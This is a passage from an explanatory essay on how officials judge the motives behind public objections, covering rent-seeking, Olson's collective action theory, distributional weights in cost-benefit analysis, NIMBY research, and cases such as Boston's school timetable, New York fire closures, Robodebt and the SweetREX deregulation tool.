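Krueger estimated that rents of all kinds in India came to 14.6 billion rupees in 1964, or 7.3 per cent of national income. Import licences accounted for about 70 per cent of these rents. For Turkey, she used prices for a sample of goods that made up about a tenth of imports in 1968. Even after allowing wholesalers a 50 per cent markup, she valued the licences at 1,404 million lira, on goods that had cost 547 million before duties. Extending this estimate to all imports implied rents of about 15 per cent of gross national product.

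Krueger called both estimates rough, and they measure the value of the rents, not what people spent to obtain them. The economics blog post *Corruption and the history of development economics* (2012), on Marginal Revolution, warns that many writers confuse the two, and that the value of the licences is only an upper bound on rent-seeking. The post gives 7.3 per cent as the figure for Turkey, but in Krueger's article it is the figure for India. Later estimates were much higher. *Rent Seeking in India* (Mohammad and Whalley, 1984) put the cost at 30 to 45 per cent of India's GNP in 1980–81. It included controls on capital, labour and domestic goods as well as trade, and assumed that people wasted the full value of the rents. These results are good evidence that controls can be very costly, but they depend so heavily on assumptions that they are poor evidence of the actual amount.

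Krueger also observed that most people who compete for rents do not think of themselves as rent-seekers, because they do it as part of ordinary business. An importer who says he only wants his fair share of the licences may well believe it, so sincerity is weak evidence that an objection has nothing to do with income.

The label "rent-seeking" can also be unfair. Krueger's other examples of rules that create rents include minimum wages and regulated taxi fares. Someone who thinks employers owe their staff a decent wage will not accept that a minimum wage is a favour. An economist can show that a rule raises somebody's income, but people may still disagree about whether that person is entitled to the extra money.

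### Which groups organise

The American economist Mancur Olson explained why some interest groups make themselves heard so much more than others. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), he began with the problem that a group's members share the benefits of a successful campaign whether or not they helped to pay for it. In *collective action* (2008), a dictionary entry, he showed how this depends on the group's size. A member who acts for the group gets a tenth of the resulting benefit if the group has ten identical members, and a millionth if it has a million.

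Suppose a tariff is worth £10 million a year to an industry of ten equal firms and costs a million customers £10 each. A firm that spent £500,000 to secure the tariff would get £1 million back, even if the other nine did nothing. No customer will spend a week fighting the tariff to save £10, especially as she would save it anyway if other people defeated it. Only the firms are therefore likely to lobby, even though the customers together lose as much as the firms gain.

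Olson concluded that large groups rarely organise unless they can compel people to contribute or can offer members something that outsiders don't get. The American Medical Association, for example, gave doctors journals and help with malpractice suits, and its political power was a by-product of these services. Small groups can organise without such inducements. Olson cited an index of American lobbies from the late 1940s in which 825 of 1,247 organisations represented business, and a count of 421 trade associations in metal products, of which 153 had fewer than 20 members. He thought single industries had more political success than business as a whole. They won tariffs and tax loopholes, while the wider business community, a large group like any other, failed to stop progressive taxation.

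Some writers think Olson underestimated large groups. Resilience's *The logic of collective action* (2013) describes how Jonathan Rauch of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, considered whether history had weakened Olson's theory. Rauch was responding to Gunnar Trumbull's book on the political power of weak interests. Environmental campaigns are hard for Olson's theory to explain, since many of their supporters gain very little personally.

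Olson said his theory was not much use for explaining charities, religious lobbies or people who work for lost causes. It could have covered charity if donors were said to give in order to gain a feeling of moral worth, but he pointed out that if economists define every action as rational in this way, no evidence could refute the theory. An AI policy adviser that found an interest behind every letter would have the same problem. If it attributed a haulier's objection to profit and a priest's to the pleasure of feeling virtuous, the word "self-interest" would no longer distinguish between them.

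Olson's argument gives officials a good reason not to treat the number of responses to a consultation as a measure of public opinion, since ten firms may each send a detailed submission while a million customers send none. But the argument doesn't justify ignoring what the submissions contain. A trade association might be the only body outside government that can afford to check a ministry's forecast for errors.

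### A road charge with winners and losers

Cost-benefit analysis partly corrects for the silence of large groups, because the analyst counts gains to people who never write in.

A city plans to charge drivers who enter the centre on weekdays. It expects 30,000 people to keep driving in and pay £500 a year each. Of these, 20,000 are office workers who travel in the rush hour. Each would save time worth £900 a year and so gain £400 overall. The other 10,000 are cleaners and care workers who drive in at six in the morning, when the roads are almost clear and no buses run. Each would save time worth only £100 a year and so lose £400. The charges would raise £15 million a year, just enough to cover the cameras, billing and enforcement. Office workers would gain £8 million a year and shift workers would lose £4 million, for a net benefit of £4 million.

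**The compensation test.** Economists often ask whether the winners from a policy could compensate the losers and still be better off, a test that Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. Here the office workers could pay the shift workers £4 million and keep £4 million, so the charge passes. But the test does not require them to pay, and without compensation the charge would leave 10,000 low-paid people £400 a year poorer so that better-paid people can get to work faster.

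Paying real compensation would answer this complaint, but the city would have to find out who works an early shift, and other drivers would have a reason to claim they do. If checking the claims cost more than £4 million a year, the scheme would no longer be worth having.

**Distributional weights.** A pound usually matters more to someone who has fewer of them. Analysts can allow for this by multiplying each person's gain or loss by a weight:

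weight = (reference income ÷ person's income)^η

Eta (η) stands for how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If the office workers' income is the reference and the shift workers earn half as much, the shift workers' weight is 2^η. How we judge the charge depends on η.

| η | Weight on shift workers' losses | Office workers' gain | Shift workers' loss | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
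| 0 | 1 | £8m | £4m | £4m |
| 1 | 2 | £8m | £8m | £0 |
| 1.3 | 2.46 | £8m | £9.8m | −£1.8m |

The British Treasury's 2022 guidance on appraising policies set η at 1.3, and at that value the charge fails. Surveys of how satisfied people are at different incomes can help estimate η, but they can't show whether a government should use weights at all. Many economists would rather judge projects in unweighted pounds and leave redistribution to taxes and benefits, which is sensible if the government then does redistribute. If the city paid each shift worker £400, they would lose nothing and the weights would no longer matter. A minister who sees only "net benefit: £4 million" does not learn that the decision depends on the choice of weights and on whether the workers are compensated.

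An objection may concern a right that is not for sale. Suppose 1,000 residents object to the cameras because the city would have a record of where everybody drives. An analyst could ask what each would pay to avoid this. If the average answer is £30, the analyst would value their objection at £30,000, which disappears when the analyst rounds the total. The answers would also depend on what people could afford.

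The analyst could instead ask how much money the residents would accept to put up with the cameras. Many might say that no amount would be enough because they think the city has no business keeping such records. Taken literally, this answer makes the cost infinite, so the charge could never pass. Analysts commonly classify such replies as protests and remove them from the sample, so the objection counts as zero. If the residents then delay the charge in court, their objection finally appears in the analysis as a cost, as the objection about who should set speed limits did.

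The city could deal with the objection by deciding whether it may keep records of this kind before it compares costs and benefits. Suppose it could sell paper permits for wardens to check by eye, at £1.5 million a year more than cameras. The net benefit would be £2.5 million with permits and £4 million with cameras, so anyone comparing the two figures would choose the cameras. If the city accepts that it may not track its residents, it will choose the permits. The residents' objection will then have changed the decision, and the city will still have its road charge.

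The calculation is useful even here because it shows that protecting privacy costs £1.5 million a year, which people can then debate. The city also shouldn't accept every claim of a right without argument. People have an incentive to claim rights, because offering money doesn't answer an objection based on a right. And a rule that nobody may ever override can block projects that would help thousands of people.

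### When the public is mistaken

Opponents of a road charge may also be wrong about what it would do. Bryan Caplan's book *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) is the best-known argument that voters make systematic errors about economics. Caplan used a 1996 survey by the Washington Post, the Kaiser Family Foundation and Harvard University, which asked the same questions of about 1,500 members of the American public and 250 economists with doctorates. Most of the public thought excessive foreign aid spending was a major reason the economy was not doing better, while nearly all the economists thought it was no reason at all. Most of the public also blamed a recent rise in petrol prices on oil companies trying to increase their profits, but most economists attributed it to supply and demand.

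Caplan tested whether the economists disagreed with the public because they were richer, had safer jobs or held different political views. He estimated what people would believe if they had an economist's training but kept their own income, job security and politics, and found that the training explained most of the gap. He concluded that the public underestimates the benefits of markets and of dealing with foreigners, cares too much about preserving jobs and is too pessimistic about the economy. His explanation is that one vote almost never decides an election, so a voter loses nothing by holding a comforting but false belief.

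Caplan thought that voters mostly vote for what they believe is good for the country but are wrong about what that is. He did not think they were especially selfish. So a driver who says that a congestion charge will not reduce traffic may simply be mistaken. An adviser who assumes the driver wants to save money will offer him a discount when he needs evidence.

In his comparison, Caplan treats the economists' answers as correct, which is often but not always reasonable. In 1996 most economists were confident that cheap imports did little lasting damage to American jobs. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson later found that competition from China had caused large job losses in the districts most exposed to it, and that those districts recovered slowly. Trade with China may still have benefited the country as a whole, but people were not showing bias when they said that imports had ruined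 their town.

Like the estimate of informed votes that Brennan considered, his statistical method can't adjust for values that the survey did not measure. People who care a lot about efficiency, for example, may be more likely to study economics. Some questions also mixed facts with values. Respondents were asked whether high taxes were a reason the economy was not doing better, and two people can agree on what taxes do to growth but disagree about what counts as "better". Rawls's burdens of judgment give other reasons why informed people might answer differently.

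Caplan's evidence is strongest on narrow claims. Foreign aid took up about 1 per cent of the federal budget, so it can't have been a big drag on the economy. An AI policy adviser can check claims like this against public accounts, but it should not conclude that a letter is mistaken just because the writer belongs to a group that often gets economics wrong.

### Wind farms and housing

Officials often describe local opponents of building projects as NIMBYs, from "not in my back yard". A NIMBY in the strict sense wants more wind farms or houses but wants other people to live next to them. The label is popular because it seems to explain, for example, why many wind projects meet fierce resistance even though surveys usually find strong public support for wind power.

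In *Wind power and the NIMBY-myth*, Wolsink (2000) argued that the NIMBY explanation is mostly wrong, and that planning institutions affect whether wind farms get built more than public attitudes do. He distinguished four kinds of objector. Some like wind power but don't want turbines near them. Some dislike turbines anywhere. Some supported wind power until they found out about a particular plan and how the developer was handling it. Others have nothing against turbines in the area but think the particular plan is bad. Only the first kind are NIMBYs, though all four may oppose the same turbines.

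Surveys and planning decisions could also diverge without anyone being inconsistent. If 80 per cent of people support wind power and the other 20 per cent write all the letters, most of the letters will be hostile. And someone who tells a pollster she supports wind power may mean she supports it only if it doesn't spoil the landscape. A developer could offer money to a NIMBY, but it would have to move the turbines to satisfy someone who thinks the site is wrong.

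Research on housing has measured the effect of distance more directly. Hankinson (2017), in *When Do Renters Behave Like Homeowners?*, surveyed 3,019 Americans and showed them pairs of imaginary buildings. The buildings differed at random in seven ways, including height, the share of flats reserved for people on low incomes and the distance from the respondent's home. This randomisation let him estimate how much each feature changed a building's chance of being chosen. He also asked whether respondents would support a 10 per cent increase in their town's housing, and told them how many homes that would mean.

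Only 28 per cent of homeowners supported the increase, compared with 59 per cent of renters. Moving a new building from two miles away to an eighth of a mile, about two minutes' walk, reduced homeowners' support by 8 percentage points if all the flats were at market rents and by 12 points if some were affordable. Renters on average did not mind having new buildings nearby, and slightly preferred affordable housing to be closer.

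The exception was renters in the most expensive fifth of cities. They supported more housing in their city as much as renters elsewhere did, but moving a market-rate building close to their home cut their support by 12 points. Hankinson also ran an exit poll of 1,660 San Francisco voters in 2015. Inman (2017), a property news site, reported that 62 per cent of the renters polled and 40 per cent of the homeowners would support banning market-rate development in their own neighbourhood.

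On the strict definition these renters are NIMBYs, because they want more homes in the city but not near their own. But Hankinson's explanation does not make them look foolish or greedy. One new building is too small to bring down rents across a city, but it may attract richer tenants and tempt a landlord on the same street to renovate and evict. In the national survey, only renters who wanted their city's house prices to fall objected to having market-rate buildings nearby, which fits this account. Their objection combines an interest in staying in their homes with a factual belief that new buildings push up nearby rents. Hankinson had little more than anecdotal evidence for that belief, so an official should investigate it first.

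His results have limits. People chose between imaginary buildings and did not have to give their reasons. He found a weaker connection when he used a rough estimate of the share of income renters spent on rent. San Francisco also has rent control, although the renters he recontacted gave similar answers whether or not they had it.

Surveys reach people who would never go to a planning meeting, while *Who Participates in Local Government?* (Einstein, Palmer and Glick, 2019) examines the people who do go. Massachusetts towns must keep detailed minutes, and most towns around Boston record the names and addresses of members of the public who speak. The researchers collected minutes from planning and zoning boards in 97 cities and towns from 2015 to 2017, coded what people said about proposals for more than one home, and matched the speakers to the state's voter list.

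Almost two-thirds of the speakers opposed new housing, and many of these opponents came to several meetings. The speakers tended to be older than other voters and were more likely to be male, to own their homes and to have lived in the town for a long time. Einstein and her colleagues compared the speakers' views with the results of a statewide vote on housing and found that the speakers were much more hostile to building than the public.

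This is close to what Olson's theory predicts. A block of flats causes noise and traffic for its neighbours, while each person who benefits from slightly lower rents across the region gains too little to give up an evening to attend a meeting. Einstein and colleagues add that many of the flats' would-be residents do not live in the town yet, so they may not hear about the meeting and have no local official to complain to. When the same towns made attending easier by moving their meetings online, the participants were still older, whiter and more likely to own their homes than other voters.

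An AI tool could summarise these meetings accurately and still mislead a council. If it reported that most speakers were against the flats, a councillor might conclude that most residents were. The tool could prevent this by stating how the speakers differ from the town's voters. Discounting the objections because elderly homeowners made them would be a mistake, because the minutes do not show whether the junction outside the proposed flats is dangerous.

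### Signs that separate interest from principle

Officials can't observe motives directly, but they can look for evidence that makes one motive more likely than another. Suppose a company with car parks in the city centre joins the campaign against the road charge and says it is defending residents' privacy. (The earlier sums ignored the company's losses.) An official could look for at least four things.

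An offer of compensation can help show why someone opposes a policy. If the company would drop its campaign in return for a tax rebate, privacy was probably not its main concern. The residents who object to tracking would likely refuse the rebate. But a company may also refuse an offer because it hopes for a better one, and people lose nothing by refusing a hypothetical offer. Accepting money doesn't prove that someone lacks principles either. A cleaner who takes her £400 may reasonably believe that people who gain from a policy ought to pay those who lose.

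Offering money can also change how people see the question. In 1993 Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of a Swiss community whether they would accept a nuclear waste store there. A little over half said yes. When the researchers added an offer of annual payments, only about a quarter did. Some residents had apparently regarded accepting the store as a duty to the country and did not want to be paid for it. An official who saw only the second result might think the residents who refused were holding out for more money.

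To see whether the objecting company applies the rule to itself, the official could check whether its car parks use cameras that read number plates and how long it keeps the records. Marble and Nall tested for a similar inconsistency among American homeowners in *Where Self-Interest Trumps Ideology*. According to Einstein and her colleagues' summary of the research, liberal homeowners generally favour redistribution but put their home values ahead of their support for affordable housing.

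Inconsistency is a useful sign, but a person who accepts turbines on one hill and opposes them on another may know that the second hill has rare birds. People may also practise what they preach because doing so requires little sacrifice. Tullock's own case shows how hard the sign can be to interpret. He wanted fewer government transfers won by rent-seeking, and he mentioned in a footnote that he was drawing an old-age pension while working full-time on a good salary. Arguing against his own interest suggests principle, but a hostile reader could call it hypocrisy to take the money. Whether he kept the pension has no bearing on whether his argument about transfers was right.

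If the city switches to paper permits and the company immediately finds a new reason to oppose the charge, privacy may have been a pretext. A new objection is a less reliable sign of pretext when it comes from ordinary residents, who often have several reasons and lead with the one they think officials will listen to. Planning boards have to decide by the zoning rules, so a neighbour has good reason to talk about traffic even if she mainly minds that nobody consulted her. When the board answers her point about traffic and she raises another, she may be getting to her real objection.

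Lobbying registers and published accounts may show that the car park company paid for every leaflet against the charge. An adviser should report that. But principled campaigns need money too, and Olson's theory suggests that large groups will often depend on a sponsor with more at stake. Sincere and self-interested people can also want the same thing, so one group's profit doesn't show that the other is insincere. The American economist Bruce Yandle gave the example of laws against selling alcohol on Sundays, which Baptists supported for religious reasons and bootleggers welcomed because the laws closed down their competition.

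A letter to a consultation seldom includes any of this evidence, such as what compensation the writer has turned down, what she thought of a similar scheme in another town, or who paid to send the letter. If an official asks an AI policy adviser for the writer's motive and it has only the letter, it can do little more than guess from her job and tone. The official would learn more by asking the writer what change to the plan would satisfy her.

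## Earlier cases in which models met public opposition

Officials were judging their opponents' motives long before they could consult chatbots. In Boston, New York and Australia, public bodies used mathematical models or automated calculations to make decisions that many people then opposed. These cases show what happens when officials can answer an objection by pointing to a calculation. They can't show how a language model treats an objection, because none of the systems read letters or wrote advice. A better algorithm would help only if the algorithm was the reason officials dismissed objections, and the reason could also be the goal they set for it or the officials themselves.

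### Boston's school timetable

A school bus can serve two or three schools in a morning if their start times are far enough apart, so changing one school's hours may mean buying more buses for another. With 100 schools and only three possible start times, there are more than 10^47 timetables, far too many to compare by hand. Ito writes in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI* that Boston had wanted to change its start times for decades but had not found an affordable way to do it.

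In 2017, Dimitris Bertsimas, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin of MIT used software to find a school timetable designed to let teenagers sleep later, get young children home before dark and give priority to special education. They also tried to distribute the good start times more fairly, because the existing timetable mostly disadvantaged lower-income families. The city wanted to do this without spending more, and The Regulatory Review put the possible savings at up to $15 million a year.

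When the city announced the new timetable in December, angry parents marched on City Hall. Some schools would have finished at 1.30 p.m., so a parent who worked until 5 p.m. would have needed three and a half hours of childcare a day. A well-paid parent might have bought it or left work early, but a cleaner paid by the hour could have lost her job. Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, and Kade Crockford of the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts supported the parents in a Boston Globe article that blamed the city's political process, not the algorithm. The school system dropped the plan the day the article appeared.

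Ito later met the MIT team and changed his mind. They showed him a photograph of the protesters, nearly all white, although white families made up only about 15 per cent of the school population. He came to think that privileged families had defended their good start times and that the mayor had "caved". Bertsimas was gentler about the parents. He told an audience in 2019 that when a change harms your own children "it is hard to see the big picture", K-12 Dive reported.

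The photograph is good evidence of who marched, but it doesn't reliably show who would have lost. Einstein and her colleagues found that people who speak at planning meetings differ from other voters, and the same may be true of people who march on City Hall. A shift worker whose child would have finished at 1.30 might have been at work during the march. Ito does not say how many low-income families would have had such a timetable, or how much worse off it would have left them. He is clearer about the gains. Many more high-school students would have started after 8 a.m., and many fewer young children would have finished after 4 p.m. The families who stood to gain held no march, perhaps because people who liked the plan paid less attention to it, as Ito suspects. Olson's theory doesn't quite predict this, since each family could have gained a lot, but people tend to complain about a loss more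 readily than they campaign for a gain.

Ito first treated the protesters as wronged citizens and then as defenders of privilege, and each description probably fits some of them. He also believes that most people would have accepted the plan if they had understood its aims, but nobody tested this. A parent could agree with every aim and still think it wrong to impose such a large loss on a few families for everyone else's benefit.

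The algorithm did not cause this problem. Its designers knew from surveys that any change would upset some families in every school, and Ito writes that they could have added limits to rule out extreme results such as the 1.30 finish. A limit would probably have reduced some of the other gains, so somebody had to decide how much one family could lose for the sake of others. The team and the school system did meet parents, but the parents never saw the trade-offs between the aims. The Globe published a simulation that let readers change the priorities and see the results, but only after the plan had failed.

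### Fire stations in New York

In 1968 New York City formed an institute with the RAND Corporation, a think tank known for military research. The fire department badly needed help. Alarms had risen from 116,000 in 1963 to 227,000 in 1968, and some fire companies (crews with their own engine or ladder truck) were going out more than 8,000 times a year, according to *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science* (Green and Kolesar, 2004). Kolesar was on the RAND team, whose members went to fires with the crews, slept in firehouses and built a computer simulation of the whole service.

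Their most useful discovery was much simpler than the simulation. The average distance to a fire falls with the square root of the number of companies available. Wallace and Wallace (2017), in *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage*, give the resulting formula for response time:

response time = k × √(area ÷ (companies − companies already out))

Here k depends on how fast the engines travel. The department divided the city into regions, grouped them by type of fire hazard and looked for regions where engines arrived faster than in others of the same type. It could close a company in one of these faster regions and still keep the response time as good as in the others of its type. An account hosted by the UFOA, the fire officers' union, calls this "improving balance".

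Suppose two districts have the same area and type of hazard. The busy district has 16 companies, with 4 usually out at fires, and the quiet district has 9, with 1 usually out. By the formula, engines take about 18 per cent less time to arrive in the busy district. Closing a company there would lengthen its response time by only about 4 per cent, if the number out stayed the same, and engines would still arrive sooner than in the quiet district. By this calculation, it is better to close a company in the district with more fires. This is reasonable if a minute's delay does equal harm in both places, but not if the busy district is full of crowded tenements where fire spreads quickly.

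In November 1972 the fire department announced that it would close six companies and move seven others. Residents and the president of the firefighters' union sued. They argued that fires had increased most in poor minority neighbourhoods, where the department had already begun sending fewer companies to each alarm. A former chief of the department supported them. In *Maye v. Lindsay*, Judge Stewart (1972) refused to stop the closures. The fire commissioner had sworn that a delay would "wreak havoc", and the residents had little data on what these changes would do. But Stewart thought they had raised a substantial question about unequal protection and asked for the case to be decided quickly.

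Residents sued again in December 1974, when the city was about to close eight more fire companies. Their witnesses said that minorities made up 90 to 99 per cent of the population in seven of the eight areas. The fire commissioner, John O'Hagan, replied that the department had relied on "objective analysis and sound fire protection principles". In *Towns v. Beame*, Judge Cannella (1974) doubted the witnesses' figures but assumed for the sake of argument that they were right. He still ruled for the city because it had chosen the companies using neutral, scientific data. He called the location of the closures "a fortuitous circumstance". He finished hearing evidence and ruled on 13 December, and the companies were to close the next morning.

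Cannella said that courts should judge only whether the cuts were discriminatory, not whether they were wise. But his ruling shows how a technical method can make a political choice hard to challenge. He took the decision to cut as given and treated the choice of companies as a matter of data. Somebody had also decided to measure response time instead of deaths or damage, and to aim for similar response times in places with very different numbers of fires. Those decisions raised practical questions, in Habermas's sense, that nobody could answer with RAND's formula.

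Some officials explained the fires by the character of the people who lived near them. In a 1970 memo, Daniel Patrick Moynihan, an adviser to President Nixon, used figures from the RAND institute and called fires a "leading indicator" of "social pathology". He thought many were more or less deliberate, which gave officials a reason to distrust the residents. Wallace and Wallace object that the figures counted every alarm, including false alarms and emergencies that weren't fires, and that proven arson was only a small share of the total. Charles Kirby, the fire chief for the South Bronx, also called fire a social problem that year, but he meant bad housing and poor sanitation. He asked for a senior fire officer to join the agencies that dealt with them.

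By 1978 the city had closed 24 company locations and permanently disbanded 10 of the companies. Green and Kolesar write that the strong analysis behind the closures helped the city defeat the lawsuits. They also say other considerations, "some overtly political", affected the decisions.

Much of the South Bronx burned or emptied during these years, and people still disagree about whether the closures were to blame. Most of the detailed accounts come from people with a stake in the answer. Wallace and Wallace, who campaigned against the closures, say the closures set off an epidemic of fires. They point out that the RAND team timed 2,000 responses but used only 15 units, none of them fire engines and 11 of them in Lower Manhattan. They also describe a memo in which Edward Ignall, a member of the team, proposed checking how fire damage varied with distance from the firehouse. They say the department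 went ahead with closures without that evidence. In a journal exchange, *Rand-HUD Fire Models* (Wallace and Wallace, 1980) questioned the team's competence and professional responsibility, and the team's defenders complained in *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models* that the pair had been repeating the same allegations for years. Joe Flood's 2010 book *The Fires* brought the charge to a wider audience. According to *Pencil Pushers the Culprit in New York Fires* (Halbur, 2010), the book blamed RAND's advice for fires in the city's poorest neighbourhoods.

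The most detailed reply to Flood comes from Catherine O'Hagan Wolfe, apparently a relative of the fire commissioner. In *"The Fires..." by Joe Flood*, she counts ten companies opened and five closed in the Bronx between 1965 and 1977. She also reports that 310 people died in fires in 1970, when the department had the most firefighters, and 245 in 1975, when it had about 2,800 fewer and the number of fires peaked. These figures weaken the claim that the cuts made fires deadlier. But her company count starts in 1965, so it includes openings from before the closures began. The Bronx also lost about 303,000 residents in the 1970s, which left fewer people at risk, and a count of deaths leaves out destroyed homes.

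Alarms had nearly doubled before the first closures, so the cuts can't have started the rise. They could have made it worse, but these accounts don't separate their effect from the effects of poverty, arson and landlords abandoning their buildings.

The firefighters' union shows why an opponent's motives are a poor guide to whether it is right. The union fought the closures, which would have increased its members' workload. It also blocked every RAND proposal to put more companies on duty in the evening, when alarms peaked, and fewer at quiet times. Those proposals might have helped the neighbourhoods the union said it was defending. An official could reasonably have suspected the union of protecting its members' working hours, or even of rent-seeking, but would still have been wrong to ignore its warnings about the Bronx.

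The formula contained no judgement about the residents or the union, and Wolfe says that RAND was not present when the department made its decisions. The people mainly responsible for dismissing the objections are those who chose what to measure, then used the measurements to answer complaints about what had been left out. The modellers are also partly responsible, because they had decided that response time was a good enough substitute for safety.

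### Robodebt

Robodebt was a much cruder system. Australia's Department of Human Services began it in 2015 to recover benefits it thought it had overpaid, according to the July 2023 report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The government wanted to save money and presented the scheme as a budget measure. The department took people's annual incomes from tax records, spread them evenly over the year and compared the result with the income people had reported when claiming benefits.

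Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, so this method goes wrong when earnings vary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a benefit of $550 a fortnight falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A woman claims it for half the year while she has no work, then finds a job and earns $26,000 in the other half. She was entitled to every payment. But if an official spreads her wages over the whole year, she seems to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, which would have entitled her to a benefit of only $100. The department would conclude that it had overpaid her by $450 in each of 13 fortnights and ask her to repay $5,850.

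People who received these demands objected that they didn't owe the money. By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism, but the government kept it going until November 2019. In 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers had advised that averaging income in this way did not comply with social security law, but the proposal went to the cabinet as though no change in the law were needed. In 2018 an outside law firm reached a similar view in a draft. The department never asked the firm to finalise it, which allowed officials to avoid acting on the advice.

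Ministers answered the public criticism by attacking the critics. The commission described a media "counter-attack" in 2017 that included "singling out recipients who complained", according to the Department of Social Services transcript *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. Bill Shorten's party had been in opposition at the time, but the passage he read out was the commission's. The commission found that Alan Tudge, the minister responsible for administering the scheme, had used the media to discourage criticism, the Goulburn Post reported. It also criticised another minister, Christian Porter, for not asking to see any legal advice his department had. SBS's *'We're not bad people'* reported that Tudge and Scott Morrison strongly rejected the findings against them. Morrison, who had been social services minister when the scheme began and later became prime minister,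 said that documents given to the commission contradicted its findings about him.

The government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023), and in 2020 it agreed to a $1.2 billion settlement. The commission also found that the scheme's projected savings had been unrealistic. In her preface, Commissioner Catherine Holmes wrote that she was surprised by how many other ways the scheme had failed the public, and she urged politicians to give up the story of taxpayer versus welfare recipient (Tasmanian Times, *Report*, 2023). A minister who believes that story can explain every complaint as an attempt to keep the money.

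Nearly everyone who disputes a debt wants to keep the money, whether or not they owe it. Some recipients had been overpaid, and the government was entitled to recover those payments. But wanting to keep the money didn't make a recipient's calculation wrong, and an official could settle the matter by checking fortnightly payslips. Robodebt was therefore mostly a dispute about facts and law rather than values. It shows that officials can treat even a checkable objection as obstruction if they believe they know why people are making it.

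The algorithm produced the false debts, and a better one would have prevented them. But officials ignored the complaints for three years, and both officials and ministers chose to defend the scheme. The pressure to save money contributed, since admitting the error would have cost the government its projected savings. Many of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations therefore concern people's duties rather than software. Holmes wanted cabinet proposals to include any legal advice on whether the law had to change. She wanted departments to finish draft advice within three months or record why they hadn't, and she called for "genuine and receptive consultation" with frontline staff.

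### Probation reform without an algorithm

Officials can ignore objections just as thoroughly without a model, as Britain's Ministry of Justice did in its 2014 probation reform, Transforming Rehabilitation. The ministry forecast £10.4 billion in economic benefits from the £3.7 billion reform, according to Gilbert. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, warned in 2016 that the payment system could not work. The warning came after the launch, but it could have led the ministry to change course sooner.

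The results depended on the measure used. Gilbert reports that a slightly smaller share of offenders reoffended, but those who did committed 22 per cent more offences each. If 50 out of 100 offenders had reoffended four times each before the reform, they would have committed 200 offences. If 48 reoffended afterwards, at the higher rate, they would have committed about 234. A minister who quoted only the share of offenders who reoffended could call this an improvement even though the public suffered more crime.

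The National Audit Office, which audits British government spending, concluded in 2019 that the ministry had set itself up to fail by rushing through reforms that created risks it could not manage. Taxpayers had to pay an extra £467 million, which covered the ministry's attempts to keep the contracts going and the cost of ending them early.

Gilbert uses the case to argue that governments should change how they make policy and use new tools, including AI, to do it. She writes that she more than once watched "four blokes from the same school" make a policy overnight in Downing Street over pizza and beer. When policies fail, she thinks, it is almost always because nobody asked the questions that would have exposed their flaws, especially of the people who had to carry them out. AI could plausibly help officials ask such questions. At any hour, an official could ask a chatbot when the ministry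 would first know whether the probation reform was working, and whether it could tell one company's results from another's, without waiting for a colleague willing to contradict the minister.

But Gilbert's own example complicates her argument. Probation staff had objected, and the ministry went ahead anyway. Ministers could have ignored the same points from a chatbot. It might have been more persuasive than the staff because nobody could accuse it of protecting its job, but ministers could also have asked it to rebut the staff's objections. And if four people with the same assumptions write the question, the answer may rest on those assumptions too.

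In her other example, nobody seems to have looked for the relevant evidence. In April 2022 the ministry told prison staff in England and Wales to stop calling prisoners "residents". Government sources presented this as an end to "woke" language that had damaged public confidence in the justice system. Gilbert found no polling on what the public wanted prisoners to be called. There was plenty of research on how labels affect the way people treat former offenders, though she admits that no study clearly shows that the word "resident" reduces reoffending. By calling the word "woke", the government's sources avoided both this research and the question of whether prisoners deserve the politer word regardless of its effects. AI could have found and summarised the research quickly, but it could not have settled that question, which is about values.

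### How common such cases are

Case histories are useful for showing how officials come to dismiss an objection, but they can't show how often this happens, because people write about cases that went badly wrong.

Other places have used the same methods and drawn much less attention. San Francisco used a similar approach to change start times at 133 public schools with more than 50,000 students, according to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now teaches. Yonkers, Trenton, Denver and Wilmington were the first to use the RAND team's model for siting firehouses, and more than 40 American police departments received the team's model for allocating patrol cars, Green and Kolesar report. Officials in these places may have changed their plans in response to objections, few people may have objected, or those who did may have given up before anyone recorded what they said.

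Famous cases also tend to be ones in which the objectors turned out to be right. A government is unlikely to set up a royal commission into a ministry that correctly ignored a bad argument. Someone who knew only about Robodebt and the probation reform might wrongly conclude that officials should nearly always give way. To find out how often officials wrongly dismiss objections, researchers would need to take all the decisions a department made in a year, including the uneventful ones, and check what happened to the objections to each decision.

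## Government documents on AI tools that analyse rules, comments and legislators

Most government documents about AI policy advisers describe how developers meant officials to use a tool, not what officials did with it, so they can't supply such a count. They are better evidence of how a tool was designed. For example, a set of instructions can show which outcome stands if nobody objects and how much work an official has to do to change it.

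### SweetREX and the default case

In the summer of 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) presented an AI tool called SweetREX to the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). Its slides described the tool as an "AI solution for regulation extermination". Democracy Forward, a legal group that opposes much of what the Trump administration does, later obtained the slides and the instructions for staff through freedom of information requests, according to FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*. These papers, *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool*, describe a process that works roughly like this:

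1. The software compares each section of the department's regulations with the statutes behind it, and recommends keeping the section, deleting it or deleting part of it.
2. Policy staff and lawyers go through the recommendations in a spreadsheet and mark where they disagree.
3. The software drafts the documents that the department needs to repeal the sections marked for deletion.
4. After the public has commented, the software groups the comments into arguments, and staff select the arguments they want in the final rule.
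5. The software drafts the final rule, and lawyers edit it.

According to the guide for reviewers, "the proposed regulatory eliminations are the default case", so a deletion goes ahead unless someone gives reasons against it. The amount reviewers are asked to write also depends on the outcome they want.

| Does a statute require the section, according to the software? | Reviewer's decision | Explanation requested | Next step |
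|---|---|---|---|
| No | Delete | None | Review of the section ends |
| No | Keep | Three or four sentences | Look for parts to delete |
| Yes | Keep | None | Look for parts to delete |
| Yes | Delete | About one sentence | Review of the section ends |

Writing three or four sentences about each section adds up when a reviewer wants to keep many of them. If the software marks 200 sections for deletion and she wants to keep half, she has to write 300 to 400 sentences, then search the sections she kept for clauses to delete. A colleague who accepts all 200 deletions and the software's reasons for them doesn't have to write anything.

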